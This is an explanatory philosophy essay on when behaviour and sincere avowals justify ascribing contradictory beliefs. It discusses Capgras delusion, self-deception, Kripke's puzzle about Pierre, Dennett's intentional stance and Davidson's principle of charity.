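# Ascribing contradictory beliefs on the evidence of behaviour

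## What belief ascription is, and how its evidence can conflict

Belief ascription is saying that a subject believes something. People do it constantly and mostly without trouble. For example, when a neighbour leaves the house with an umbrella, we infer that she thinks it will rain. Ascription becomes difficult when a person sincerely says one thing and acts as if the opposite were true. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person can hold contradictory beliefs, and about whether a theory of belief must settle every such case. Two cases, one from psychiatry and the other from writing on self-deception, show the difficulty.

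### Two cases

Capgras syndrome is a rare psychiatric condition in which a patient maintains that an identical impostor has replaced someone close to them. The patient still recognises that person's looks and manner, according to the clinical review *Beyond the Imposter*. *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions* (Rose, Buckwalter and Turri, 2014) describes Don, a Capgras patient invented for an experiment on how people ascribe beliefs. Don suffered a brain injury when a truck hit his car. Over the next year he recovered his speech, his intelligence and nearly all of his social skills. About a year after the accident, he told his wife Katherine that she was an impostor, and he repeated this every day. Yet he still ate with her, went to the cinema with her, and shared a house and a bed with her, as he had for years before the accident.

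Don's story closely follows that of a real patient, DS, whom William Hirstein and V. S. Ramachandran described in 1997. DS was a middle-aged man who, like Don, had suffered a brain injury in a traffic accident and recovered well. He regularly told his doctors, family and friends that impostors had replaced his parents, and he maintained this when confronted with evidence against it. He said of his father, "He's a nice guy, but he isn't my father, Doctor." Rose and colleagues report that Capgras patients typically go on sharing their lives with the supposed impostor and do not typically call the police, run away or turn violent. Coltheart, Langdon and McKay note in *Delusional Belief* that these patients also do not try to find out where the missing spouse has gone.

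The other case comes from the philosopher Amélie Rorty (1988), and *Against the Deflationary Account of Self-Deception* (Porcher, 2012) quotes her description. Dr Androvna, a cancer specialist, has begun to ignore and misdescribe symptoms of her own that even the most junior premedical student would recognise as the late stages of an incurable cancer. She was never particularly private, but she now deflects her friends when they try to talk about her condition. Though she is young, far from rich and never planned her finances, she is drawing up a detailed will. She seldom wrote letters and was reticent about her affections, but she has started sending effusive letters to distant friends and relatives, hinting at farewells and urging them to visit soon.

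### Belief and the evidence for it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* describes belief as, roughly, the attitude a person has whenever he or she takes something to be true. This philosophical sense is broader than the everyday one, which tends to suggest religion or a considered opinion. Most beliefs in this sense are mundane, such as people's beliefs that there is a mug on the desk or that they have heads, and people are thinking about hardly any of them at a given moment. What a person believes is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. For example, "snow is white" and its German translation express the same proposition. Philosophers write p for any proposition and not-p for its denial.

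Nobody can observe a belief directly in daily life, so people ascribe beliefs on two broad kinds of evidence, sincere avowals and non-verbal behaviour. A sincere avowal is a statement that p which the subject makes without meaning to deceive, joke or recite, so an actor who announces on stage that the king is dead does not avow it. Patients' reports of their delusions usually count as sincere avowals, because patients typically make them sincerely and with conviction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009). Non-verbal behaviour is everything else the subject does that bears on what he or she believes, such as sleeping arrangements and visits to a lawyer.

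Both speech and action can mislead as evidence of belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason not to say so. No single belief produces an action without desires and other beliefs. Someone who expects rain will carry an umbrella only if she also thinks umbrellas keep water off and wants to stay dry. So a man who stays at home with a woman he calls an impostor might believe what he says and have some reason to stay.

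In a conflict case, some of the evidence supports ascribing the belief that p and some supports ascribing the belief that not-p. Don's words conflict with his deeds. In Androvna's case, much of the conflict is within her non-verbal behaviour, because she ignores the symptoms but also makes the will. Porcher notices that self-deceived people sometimes act in both ways like this, so deciding whether words count for more than deeds would leave part of Androvna's case unresolved.

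Not everyone with a delusion is a conflict case. *Capgras syndrome in an elderly patient with severe organic comorbidities and aggression* (Zigic and Aljukic, 2025) describes a man of 84 who accused his wife of being another woman, demanded to see her identity card and threatened to report her to the police. When she locked herself in the bathroom, he broke down the door. His words and actions agreed, so an observer would have little hesitation in ascribing to him the belief that she was an impostor.

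Belief also comes in degrees. A person's degree of belief in a proposition is their confidence in it, expressed as a number from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). Someone whose degree of belief that it will rain is 0.3 might pack a raincoat without believing that it will rain. Similarly, Alfred Mele interprets Androvna as believing only that there is a significant chance that she has cancer.

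### Four states that sound alike

"He believes it and he doesn't" can describe several quite different things. Let p be the proposition that Katherine is Don's wife, so that calling her an impostor amounts to asserting not-p. Write Bp for "Don believes that p", ¬ for "it is not the case that" and ∧ for "and". Then the following are distinct:

- Bp and B¬p: Don believes that Katherine is his wife, and at the same time he believes that she is not. He has contradictory beliefs.
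- B(p ∧ ¬p): Don has a single belief, that Katherine both is and is not his wife. He believes a contradiction.
- Bp and ¬Bp: Don believes that Katherine is his wife, and it is not the case that he believes it.
- Bp at one time, then B¬p and no longer Bp at a later time: Don has changed his mind.

Not believing that Katherine is Don's wife (¬Bp) is different from believing that she isn't (B¬p). A stranger who has never heard of her has no opinion, so only ¬Bp is true of him. Bp and ¬Bp cannot both be true of Don, however odd his mind, because one is the negation of the other. Bp and B¬p ascribe two different beliefs to him, and whether he can hold both is a question about minds.

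In *Further Considerations about Belief* (1973), the philosopher David Armstrong argues that a person can believe p and believe not-p at the same time, but cannot both believe p and fail to believe it. He allows that "he believes it and he doesn't" may have a point in borderline cases, much as "it is raining and it is not raining" has a point in a Scotch mist. Such remarks reflect the vagueness of the word "believes" and don't make it possible to both believe p and fail to believe it.

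Armstrong's least controversial example is the unnoticed contradiction, in which a person believes p and also believes q, but q is equivalent to not-p and the equivalence is hard to see. For example, a tenant might accept a clause on page two of a lease and another on page forty whose double negatives hide that it contradicts the first. Few would refuse to ascribe both beliefs to her. Armstrong also holds that people can have beliefs whose contradiction is quite obvious. He thinks the mind is large and untidy, and that someone may believe p and believe not-p without ever bringing the two together, perhaps for emotional reasons.

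Does such a person then believe the absurdity that p and not-p? Only on a further assumption:

1. Don believes that p.
2. Don believes that not-p.
3. Whenever someone believes one proposition and believes another, that person believes the conjunction of the two: if Bp and Bq, then B(p ∧ q).
4. So Don believes that p and not-p: B(p ∧ ¬p).

The argument is valid, but it depends on line 3, the psychological claim that someone who believes p and believes q automatically believes "p and q". Logic guarantees only that if p and q are both true, "p and q" is true as well. In Armstrong's untidy mind, beliefs don't combine automatically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) takes the same view, that holding two contradictory beliefs is strange but possible, because one can have both without believing their conjunction. Believing both in full awareness looks impossible.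 Yet if a self-deceiver is someone who has talked himself out of what he still believes, he seems to need just that state of mind, a puzzle that philosophers of self-deception call the static paradox.

Degrees of belief give a separate reason to doubt line 3. Suppose believing something means being at least 0.9 confident of it. A careful person who is 0.9 confident of each of two unrelated propositions should be only 0.81 confident that both are true (0.9 × 0.9), so she believes each but not their conjunction. Such caution will not lead her to contradictory beliefs. Her confidences in p and not-p should add up to 1, so both can exceed one half only if her confidences are out of order. Caution is therefore enough to make line 3 fail as a general rule, but a case with both Bp and B¬p requires something like Armstrong's disorder.

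His explanation fits Androvna better than Don. One can imagine a frightened doctor who never thinks about the will and the symptoms together. But every day Don tells Katherine that she is an impostor and then sits down to dinner with her. If he has both beliefs, it is hard to see what keeps them separate.

Another argument tries to show that contradictory beliefs would require the impossible state of believing and not believing the same thing. If believing not-p always ruled out believing p, then B¬p would entail ¬Bp, and Don would have to be in that state. Aristotle argued along these lines. Tarnowski (2020), in *Is Having Contradictory Beliefs Possible?*, reconstructs the argument: beliefs are properties of a mind, the belief that p and the belief that not-p are contrary properties, and nothing can have contrary properties at once. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz objected that it is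 the propositions that contradict each other. It does not follow that the two states of believing them exclude each other, just as two books that contradict each other can sit on the same shelf. Armstrong's position depends on this objection, which seems to succeed.

Of the four states, changing one's mind is the easiest to mistake for contradictory beliefs, because evidence about a person usually accumulates over hours or months. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an official who destroys the records of his own wrongdoing and plants false ones, including a diary, expecting to forget that he did so. A year later he has forgotten, reads the diary and believes he is innocent. He never held both beliefs at once. A belief could also change within a day. Coltheart and colleagues point out that the conviction of many deluded patients rises and falls. A patient who calls his wife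 an impostor at noon may have stopped believing it by bedtime. Evidence of contradictory beliefs therefore has to show that the person holds both at the same time.

### Predicting a subject by its beliefs

Ascribing beliefs lets people predict one another, and the American philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of belief on this. His *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do, which a chess computer can illustrate. From the physical stance, an observer works out the machine's next state from its material make-up and the laws of physics. This would always work in principle, but it is hopeless for choosing a reply to a chess move. From the design stance, the observer ignores the wiring and assumes that the machine will do what its designers built it to do. Most computer users predict their machines this way, and it fails only when something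 breaks. From the intentional stance, the observer ignores even the details of the design and treats the computer as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predicts that it will act to get what it wants. For example, the observer may reason that the computer will not take a knight because it knows that it would then lose its rook, and it does not want to.

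The prediction depends on the player being rational. The method would fail for a player that knew the capture would lose it a rook, wanted to keep the rook and took the knight anyway. So in Dennett's intentional stance, the observer starts from the ideal that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs and have "no contradictory pairs of beliefs", then revises it downward as circumstances require. In this essay Dennett leaves aside how to revise for real irrationality, which he considers a particularly knotty problem of interpretation.

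Dennett claims that being a believer is simply being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity. This goes further than treating the stance as a useful technique, which many people could accept. He places his claim between two simpler views. A realist thinks that whether a person has a certain belief is an internal matter of fact, like whether he has a certain virus, and that outsiders can guess at it more or less well. An interpretationist thinks it is more like whether he has style, which depends partly on the interests of the person asking. Dennett draws on both views, holding that beliefs are objective but that only someone who adopts the stance can discern them, and only its success confirms that they are there.

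Many philosophers hold the opposing view that a belief is a representation the subject stores and draws on when it is relevant, so that behaviour is a symptom of the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy frames the issue as whether a person's overall disposition to act as though p is true is what believing p consists in, or merely an outward sign of it.

Conflict cases are a problem for any account of belief, but a bigger one for the view that belief is whatever makes the predictions work. Suppose a friend of Androvna's wants to predict what she will do next week. Ascribing the belief that she is dying explains the will and the letters, but not why a cancer specialist would neglect her own symptoms. Ascribing the belief that she is well leaves the farewells unexplained. Someone who believes she is dying puts her affairs in order, and someone who believes she is well doesn't bother,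 so ascribing both beliefs gives the friend two predictions and no way to choose between them. According to Porcher, contradictory beliefs seem puzzling mainly because, if beliefs guide action, a contradictory pair appears to explain and predict nothing. If belief consists in predictive success, a pair that predicts nothing is not a pair of beliefs.

The friend could add, for instance, that one belief governs what Androvna does at her desk and the other what she does in front of a mirror. That would restore the predictions, but they would then depend largely on the added information about which belief operates when. The friend would also have abandoned the first step of the method, which was to treat Androvna as a single rational agent. Dennett allows for revising downward, which leaves room for this change, but he doesn't show how to make it.

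A realist can treat the same evidence as a doctor treats one positive test and one negative. The patient either has the virus or doesn't, and the conflict shows only that one test was wrong. Perhaps Don's head contains a stored representation that Katherine is an impostor, or one that she is his wife, or both, and with a good enough psychology we might find out which. Tarnowski applies the same distinction to the ban on contradictory beliefs. For a realist, the ban is a factual claim, like the claim that it cannot be night and day at once, and evidence about minds could overturn it. For someone who defines belief by its usefulness in describing agents, the ban is a rule of method against describing anyone as having contradictory beliefs, and one challenges it by showing that such descriptions are useful, as Tarnowski thinks they sometimes are.

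The realist faces difficulties too. The form of the stored representation matters, because one store can hold two contradictory sentences, but a single map cannot show the mountain both north of the river and not north of it. Anyone who thinks of beliefs as map-like therefore has to posit a second map. On the usual account, a stored representation must also be ready for use in reasoning and in deciding what to do if it is to be a belief, and Don's representation of Katherine as an impostor seems to play no part in his deciding where to sleep. Coltheart and colleagues reply that action needs motives as well as beliefs, that deluded patients have disturbed emotions, and that some may see that acting on the delusion would put them in hospital. This makes Don's staying at home weaker evidence against the belief than it first appears, but the realist still has to explain how much of a belief's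 usual role a state can fail to play and still be the belief that Katherine is an impostor.

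## The rules for ascribing belief and the demand that they cover every case

Whether a belief is a stored representation or a pattern in behaviour, anyone who ascribes one has to get to it from evidence. An ascription rule states what evidence is enough, or is needed, to ascribe a belief. People seldom state the rules they follow, but two simple ones cover most of everyday practice. For any subject S and any proposition p:

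- (A) If S sincerely avows that p, then S believes that p.
- (N) If a belief that p is the best explanation of S's non-verbal behaviour, then S believes that p.

The evidence described in each of the two rules is sufficient for ascribing a belief, but not necessary. A woman may believe that it is raining even if she has never mentioned the rain or has no reason to go out in it.

The American philosopher Saul Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle About Belief*, formulated a careful version of rule A. He called it the disquotational principle because it goes from a sentence in quotation marks to a belief reported without them. Under this principle, a normal English speaker who sincerely assents to a sentence after thinking about it believes what the sentence expresses. "Normal" means that the speaker uses the words in the standard way, and the requirement to think first excludes slips of the tongue.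 Kripke considered the principle self-evident with these conditions, but Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, argues that someone may endorse the claim that the working poor deserve as much respect as the well paid and still not fully believe it, because belief also requires living accordingly.

Rule N has its own safeguard in the words "best explanation". A man's shivering on a cold platform is no evidence of what he believes, because the cold explains it. Much of the argument over conflict cases is about which behaviour passes this test.

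### From two rules to a contradiction

Let p again be the proposition that Katherine is Don's wife. Applied to Don at the dinner table, the rules give this result:

1. Don sincerely avows that not-p.
2. The best explanation of Don's non-verbal behaviour is a belief that p.
3. So, by A, Don believes that not-p: B¬p.
4. And, by N, Don believes that p: Bp.

Lines 3 and 4 ascribe contradictory beliefs to Don, but the lines themselves do not contradict each other. Both could be true if, as Armstrong thought, a person can hold contradictory beliefs at the same time.

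The argument also applies to people without brain injuries. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, describes a visitor on a glass bridge over the Grand Canyon who knows how strong the glass is and sincerely says that she is in no danger. Yet she trembles, sweats and hurries across. He also describes Ben, who hears that roadworks will close the bridge he takes to work. Ben thinks to himself that he will have to go the long way round, and he would say so if asked. Yet when he drives to work, he sets off on the old route and allows no extra time. If beliefs best explain the trembling and the driving, A and N yield contradictory beliefs in both cases.

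The trouble becomes worse with one more rule, the one behind Aristotle's argument:

- (C) If S believes that not-p, then S does not believe that p.

The argument about Don can now continue:

5. By C, from line 3, Don does not believe that p: ¬Bp.
6. So, from lines 4 and 5, Bp ∧ ¬Bp.

Line 6 is a contradiction in the theory, so the theorist has to give up one of the three rules or one of the two claims about the evidence.

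Ordinary talk often seems to assume C. Asked whether Ben thinks the bridge is open, a colleague might answer, "No, he thinks it's closed," as if believing that it is closed ruled out believing that it is open. Kripke uses a restricted form of C as a test. If a speaker is logical enough that, after reflection, she does not hold beliefs of the forms p and not-p at once, and she assents to "not-p", we may conclude that she does not believe p. Kripke adds that the test needs to work only for people who are aware of both beliefs and have some respect for logic, since noticing the contradiction would shake their confidence in one belief or the other. Whether Don is such a person is part of the dispute, so we can't use the restricted form to derive line 5.

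Many philosophers accept something close to C as a norm. In *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, O'Brien treats it as generally agreed that a rational thinker should not believe both p and not-p. But people often believe things they shouldn't, so although the norm gives a reason to criticise Don if he has both beliefs, it cannot show that he lacks one of them.

One of the most common views of self-deception ascribes contradictory beliefs to the self-deceiver. In 1994 the philosopher Steven Hales called this the contradiction strategy and argued that it is inconsistent with plausible common-sense principles for ascribing beliefs. He also criticised other assumptions its defenders make, and concluded that the strategy fails as an account of self-deception.

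A friend of Dr Androvna's who accepts rule C but ascribes to her both the belief that she is dying and the belief that she is well has contradicted herself. How much this counts against ascribing both beliefs depends on how strict C is. If C holds only for the most part, like the principle that people remember their own names, self-deceivers are plausible exceptions. If C holds without exception, it rules out the contradiction strategy, but defenders of the strategy will reject so strict a rule because it contradicts their claim. They would need an independent reason to accept it, and everyday usage is a weak one because it developed around ordinary cases.

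### Kripke's Pierre

Kripke's example shows that the problem in Don's case does not depend on mixing two kinds of evidence, since it also arises for a theorist who relies on words alone. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He has heard wonderful things about a distant city and sincerely says, "Londres est jolie." The French counterpart of the disquotational principle implies that he believes what that sentence expresses. Kripke adds a principle of translation, that a true sentence remains true when correctly translated, and concludes that Pierre believes that London is pretty.

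Later Pierre moves to an ugly part of London. His neighbours know no French, so he learns English by talking with them, not by translating. He learns to call the city "London", likes little of what he sees and sincerely says, "London is not pretty." He doesn't realise that this is the city he calls "Londres", and he still stands by everything he said in French. Without any evidence from his non-verbal behaviour, Rule A now yields both that he believes that London is pretty and that he believes that it is not pretty.

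Kripke goes through the four possible responses and finds each of them unacceptable.

If Pierre's French words no longer count, then either he never believed that London was pretty or he has stopped believing it. But Pierre in France was just like Marie, who speaks only French and says the same thing. If he never believed it, then what Marie believes now would depend on whether she moves abroad one day. He does not seem to have stopped believing it either, since he insists that he has not changed his mind about anything.

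Discounting what Pierre says in English is no better. If an electric shock wiped out his French and all his memories of France, he would be exactly like his neighbours, who believe that London is not pretty. A shock that only destroys memories can hardly give him a new belief, so he must have had that belief before the shock.

Counting neither set of words combines the difficulties of discounting each. Counting both means saying that Pierre contradicts himself, which Kripke thinks is unfair. Pierre might be a leading logician who would never let a contradiction pass, but he lacks information. Kripke also gives a variant in which Pierre had said in French only that if New York is pretty, London is too. Together with his English remark that London is not pretty, this implies that New York isn't pretty either. Yet it would be bad reasoning for Pierre to conclude this, because as far as he knows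 the two remarks concern different cities.

So far the contradiction is only among Pierre's beliefs. Kripke moves it into the theory by strengthening the disquotational principle so that it runs in both directions. Provided that shyness or secrecy does not hold them back, people are ready to assent to a sentence exactly when they believe what it expresses. Let p now be the proposition that London is pretty:

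1. Pierre assents to "Londres est jolie", so, by disquotation and translation, Bp.
2. Pierre is not ready to assent to "London is pretty", so, by the two-way principle, ¬Bp.
3. So Bp ∧ ¬Bp.

This derivation does not use C or require Pierre to believe that London is ugly. In another version Kripke tells, the neighbours think they have seen too little of the city to judge it, and Pierre agrees. He then has no opinion to express in English, but the contradiction still follows.

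A two-way rule also produces a contradiction in Don's case. Don isn't ready to assent to "Katherine is my wife", so a two-way version of A yields that he does not believe it, while N yields that he does. This explains why Marley-Payne calls the links between belief and speech and between belief and action incompatible if both are fully general. He takes the fully general link between belief and speech to mean that we say what we believe, as well as believing what we say. The one-way rules A and N are compatible unless someone adds C.

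Kripke uses a case in a single language to answer the suggestion that translating "Londres" as "London" causes the problem. Peter hears of a famous pianist called Paderewski and agrees that Paderewski had musical talent. From other people he hears of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski. Peter has a low opinion of politicians' musical gifts, so he assumes that these were two different men and says that Paderewski had no musical talent. They were the same man, and the case involves no translation beyond taking Peter's English at face value.

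Pierre resembles the tenant with the contradictory lease, except that she could find her mistake by reading more carefully, whereas he could not find his by thinking. Frances (1999), in *Contradictory Belief and Epistemic Closure Principles*, argues on these grounds that a fully rational person can have contradictory beliefs. People cannot always tell by reflection how their beliefs are related. For example, someone who has heard of the elements einsteinium and fermium may wonder whether these are two names for one element, and she cannot find out by reflection. Frances therefore keeps the disquotational principle and gives up the restricted form of C.

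That seems a fair description of Pierre, but it does not fit Don. Telling Pierre that Londres is London would end his trouble at once. Evidence did not persuade DS, the real patient behind Don's story. So ignorance of a fact about names does not explain the mismatch between Don's words and actions.

### Rules that give way to opposing evidence

A cautious theorist could try to avoid the contradiction by having each rule apply only when nothing speaks against it:

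- (A′) If S sincerely avows that p, and no evidence supports ascribing the belief that not-p, then S believes that p.
- (N′) If a belief that p is the best explanation of S's non-verbal behaviour, and no evidence supports ascribing the belief that not-p, then S believes that p.

These weakened rules can never yield both Bp and B¬p, because that would require unopposed evidence for p and unopposed evidence for not-p, and each would oppose the other. C then has nothing to apply to, so the contradiction no longer follows. But the weakened rules also give no verdict on Don.

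In the table, "blank" means that the rules yield no verdict. Entries without a label hold for the original and the weakened rules alike.

| | Behaviour supports p | No relevant behaviour | Behaviour supports not-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avows p | Bp | Bp | A and N: Bp and B¬p (with C, a contradiction). A′ and N′: blank |
| Avows neither | Bp | Blank under every version | B¬p |
| Avows not-p | A and N: Bp and B¬p (with C, a contradiction). A′ and N′: blank | B¬p | B¬p |

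Don belongs in the bottom left cell, and the 84-year-old man who threatened to report his wife to the police belongs in the bottom right. The original rules leave only the centre cell blank, and the weakened rules leave three blank.

The central cell contains people in different conditions. The stranger who has never heard of Katherine belongs there. *Against dispositionalism* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum 2017) quotes an example from Dennett that belongs there too: most people have never said or done anything that bears on whether wild zebras wear overcoats. Yet it is natural to think they believe that zebras don't. Kripke's two-way principle would distinguish the two cases, since most people would readily assent to "Wild zebras don't wear overcoats" if asked, while the stranger would not assent to anything about Katherine's marriage. But the same principle produced the contradiction about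 Pierre.

The table is also too small, because it has no place for behaviour like Androvna's, some of which supports one belief and some the other. If N applies to her behaviour as a whole, perhaps no single belief explains it best. If N applies piece by piece, it yields both beliefs, so her behaviour alone produces the conflict, as speech alone does in Pierre's case. Adding a "mixed" row and a "mixed" column gives sixteen cells. The weakened rules leave ten blank, nine because the evidence conflicts and one because there is none.

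In practice they would leave even more people without a verdict. Taken literally, A′ stops applying when there is even slight opposing evidence. If the visitor's trembling counts as evidence that she thinks she is in danger, the theorist may no longer say she believes the bridge is safe, despite all she knows about the glass. Few people's conduct perfectly fits everything they say. The obvious fix is to require opposing evidence of a certain strength, but A′ provides no way to decide how strong it must be.

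Frances describes another problem with setting avowals aside. Peter grows up near a philosopher called Hellman. Twenty-eight years after first learning of him, Peter hears Hellman give a piano recital and takes him for someone else. If we now deny that Peter has the beliefs he expresses about Hellman, we must say either that he had almost none during those 28 years, when he wasn't confused at all, or that he lost them at the recital. Frances finds both implausible. A′ doesn't quite commit a theorist to either, because declining to ascribe a belief is different from denying it. But the rule allows the theorist to ascribe to Peter the belief that his old neighbour is a philosopher only until the recital, even though Peter's view of the neighbour hasn't changed.

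### How much a theory of ascription must cover

Are the blanks a fault? They are if a theory of ascription has to give a verdict for every pattern of evidence, conflict cases included. Call this demand the completeness requirement, which is a working name and not an established term. It could mean any of these:

- some verdict for every case, with "indeterminate" allowed;
- a yes or no for every case;
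- an explanation of all the subject's behaviour.

The rules should give at least some verdict in the conflict cells, because easy cases do not distinguish one theory from another. Almost any rules will ascribe to the man of 84 the belief that his wife is an impostor. A theorist who leaves the conflict cells blank avoids the cases in which the theory could turn out to be wrong. Kripke takes a similar line about Pierre. He compares the puzzle with the Liar paradox, which arises from sentences such as "this sentence is false". He thinks any theory of belief and names has to deal with Pierre, just as any theory of truth has to deal with the Liar.

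The demand that the rules cover every case is too easy to meet. A theorist can add to the weakened rules that in every remaining case it is indeterminate whether S believes p. The theory is then complete, but we know no more about Don than before. The added rule would also often be false. Calling a belief indeterminate makes a claim about the subject, but a case may be undecided only because the observer has too little evidence. Someone we know only from a photograph still has many definite beliefs. So the verdict "indeterminate" is useful only if the theorist can say what makes a case indeterminate and how this differs from a lack of evidence.

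The demand for a yes or no is much stronger. Kripke presses it in Pierre's case. He grants that one can describe the situation fully without the word "believes", by listing the sentences Pierre accepts and how he learned each name, but he holds that this does not answer the question "Does Pierre, or does he not, believe that London is pretty?" Frances, too, resists the suggestion that such questions have no definite answer. When Peter's sister asks him in 1984 whether their old neighbour was a philosopher, he says yes because he believes it. Frances expects him to go on believing it for many more years, both during the recital and after it.

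Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give the demand a theoretical basis. They take beliefs to be stored representations and accept, at least for the sake of argument, that there is always a definite fact about whether a person has a given belief. They argue that cases seem to lack an answer because philosophers describe them too briefly. For instance, if we are told only that a person gradually lost the ability to recall or recognise someone's name over a lifetime, we cannot tell whether the memory has gone or has only become hard to reach. Testing what the person can still recall or recognise would help to settle this.

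For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, it is an experimental question whether a person who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than 127. Retrieving a stored belief should take less time than inferring a new one, so response times would be evidence of whether the person already had the belief or inferred it when asked.

In *In-Between Believing* (2001), Schwitzgebel argues that people are often in states in which it is not quite accurate to say either that they believe p or that they do not. His *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* treats "believe" as a vague word, so a careful speaker will sometimes neither ascribe a belief nor deny it. Nobody thinks a theory of baldness must classify every man as bald or not bald, and doing so would require drawing an arbitrary line.

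Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are surely right that more facts would settle many of the hard cases. Their reply is less convincing when we already know all the facts. By their own account, access to a stored representation comes in degrees, since it may be available to more or fewer mental processes, and more or less easily. They can still insist on a yes or no answer by making storage alone the test of belief. But then a man would still believe that his old teacher's name was Harris even if no prompt could ever bring the name back, and that isn't what most people mean by believing something.

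Demanding a yes-or-no answer does not by itself force anyone to choose between p and not-p, because whether Don believes p and whether he believes not-p are separate questions. Both can be answered "yes" unless C is true. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow contradictory beliefs.

The demand to explain all the behaviour comes from a different worry, that a theorist can reach a definite verdict by ignoring half of the evidence. Porcher objects to Mele's interpretation of Androvna on these grounds. If Androvna believes that she is well and merely suspects that she has cancer, her degree of belief that she is well should stay between 0.5 and 1. That could explain some uneasiness, but not the will and the farewell letters, which suggest that at times she is more confident of being ill than of being well. To explain those with a single belief, Mele would have to let her confidence vary all the way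 from 0 to 1.

Porcher then shows that this repair would neither explain nor predict anything. Whenever Androvna ignored a symptom, the observer would ascribe the belief that she is well, and whenever she wrote a letter, the belief that she is ill. Every piece of behaviour would have a matching belief, but only because the observer had waited to see what she did. Anyone willing to adjust the beliefs after each action can therefore meet the explanatory demand, which is a reason to be wary of it. Porcher expects theories to account for all of a self-deceiver's behaviour but rejects the demand for a yes-or-no answer, preferring a detailed description of how the person tends to act and react. So one can accept either demand without the other, and the explanatory demand is not just a stricter form of the yes-or-no demand.

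The main argument against the demand is that beliefs do not cause everything people do. Fear might make the visitor sweat on the glass bridge, and habit might put Ben on his old route. A theory of fear should explain the sweat, rather than a theory of belief. It is reasonable to expect psychology as a whole to explain all the behaviour, but to expect someone who ascribes beliefs only to have a reason for setting a piece of behaviour aside, other than that it conflicts with the ascription.

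Kripke's paper contains a caution against all three demands. He insists that Pierre's case needs an answer but admits that he has none, and he suggests that our normal ways of ascribing belief may break down in such a case. He ends with the lawyers' saying that hard cases make bad law, and refuses to draw conclusions from the case about the meaning of names.

### The possible ways out

The contradiction about Don depended on rules A, N and C and on two claims about the evidence. Philosophers have proposed several ways to escape it:

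- Ascribe both beliefs. This keeps A and N and gives up C.
- Ascribe neither belief. This weakens both A and N, and fills the blank cells with some other description, such as Schwitzgebel's in-between state.
- Rank the evidence. Either A or N keeps its full force, and the other gives way when words and actions conflict.
- Ascribe one belief and a different attitude. Don might believe what he says, for example, while some other state of mind that resembles belief guides what he does, or the reverse.
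- Explain part of the behaviour by a non-intentional cause, which is one that does not work by giving the subject a reason. All three rules can stay, because the behaviour in question was never evidence of a belief. Hales's own account of self-deception is of this kind.

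## Ascribing both beliefs

The simplest response to a conflict case is to accept all the evidence and ascribe both beliefs. This suits a traditional picture of self-deception, in which a self-deceiver does to himself what a liar does to other people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* gives the example of William, who has deceived himself into believing that he will be the next Marcel Proust. A liar believes the opposite of what he persuades his victim to believe. William is both liar and victim, so he must also believe that he will not be the next Proust.

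The main objection to ascribing both beliefs, which Androvna's friend has already met, is that a contradictory pair explains nothing. Most defences are attempts to answer it.

### A pair that fits whatever happens

Suppose Dr Androvna wants her relatives to inherit without trouble if she dies soon, but would rather not spend her evenings on paperwork if she doesn't. Let p be the proposition that she is dying.

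1. If she believes that p, she has a reason to draw up a will now.
2. If she believes that not-p, she has a reason to put it off.
3. She believes both, so she has a reason to draw up the will and a reason to put it off.

A friend who ascribes both beliefs to Androvna and then hears that she has drawn up her will can say that she did so because she believes she is dying. If Androvna had gone to the cinema instead, the friend could have said that she went because she believes she is well. The friend can explain whatever Androvna does, but can't use the two beliefs to predict which it will be.

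The explanation is poor even after the event. It doesn't show the friend why Androvna drew up the will rather than putting it off. Her belief that she was dying can't explain that alone, because she had the same desire and also believed that she was well. Something else made the difference, and the friend has not identified it. Porcher, in *Can anosognosia vindicate traditionalism about self-deception?*, concludes that contradictory beliefs have "no explanatory power at all" and that an observer with conflicting evidence should ascribe neither.

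If the will is the only evidence of which belief is stronger, saying that the stronger belief determines the action does not help, because the friend would again be choosing the belief to match the action.

The objection that the pair is compatible with any behaviour goes a little too far. A cancer specialist with no opinion about her own health would probably order a scan, but she has no need of one if she is sure that she is dying or sure that she is well. So the pair predicts that she won't order a scan. But the pair predicts only what each belief predicts by itself, so one belief is enough to explain it. The friend wanted both beliefs in order to explain the will and the neglected symptoms, and the two beliefs make conflicting predictions about those.

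### Davidson and the people of Gullible

The American philosopher Donald Davidson raised a more general difficulty. He held that we can work out what people believe only by assuming that most of their beliefs are consistent and true, which philosophers call the principle of charity. The assumption matters most when the interpreter doesn't know the speaker's language at the start, since every guess about what a word means is then also a guess about what the speaker believes. But we also make it when we share the speaker's language. In an example of W. V. Quine's, which O'Brien quotes, an English speaker answers a question with "Yes and no". We take him to understand the question in two ways, because he is less likely to be affirming and denying the same thing.

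Davidson's reason was that a belief is the belief it is because of its connections with other beliefs, with desires and with the world. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, quotes his example of someone who supposedly believes it is about to rain. If this person wanted to stay dry but had no tendency to take an umbrella, or believed that whenever it rains it pours but did not expect it to pour, we would start to doubt that we had identified the belief correctly. With enough such failures, we would have no reason to say the belief was about rain.

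This makes irrationality hard to understand, as Davidson (2004) acknowledges in *Problems of Rationality*. The puzzle arises when someone's beliefs, feelings and actions do not fit together by that person's own standards. Climbing Everest without oxygen may be foolish, but a climber who has weighed up the dangers and still wants to go presents no such puzzle. Davidson allowed that a person may have two contradictory beliefs, but he thought nothing could justify ascribing a single, obviously contradictory one, such as the belief that a man is both bald and not bald.

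O'Brien finds three conditions in Davidson's work for ascribing contradictory beliefs to a person. Most of the person's other beliefs must be consistent, something must keep the person from being aware of both contradictory beliefs at once, and the person must be able to recover from the contradiction. Androvna might satisfy all three. Don is a worse candidate because he shows no sign of recovering.

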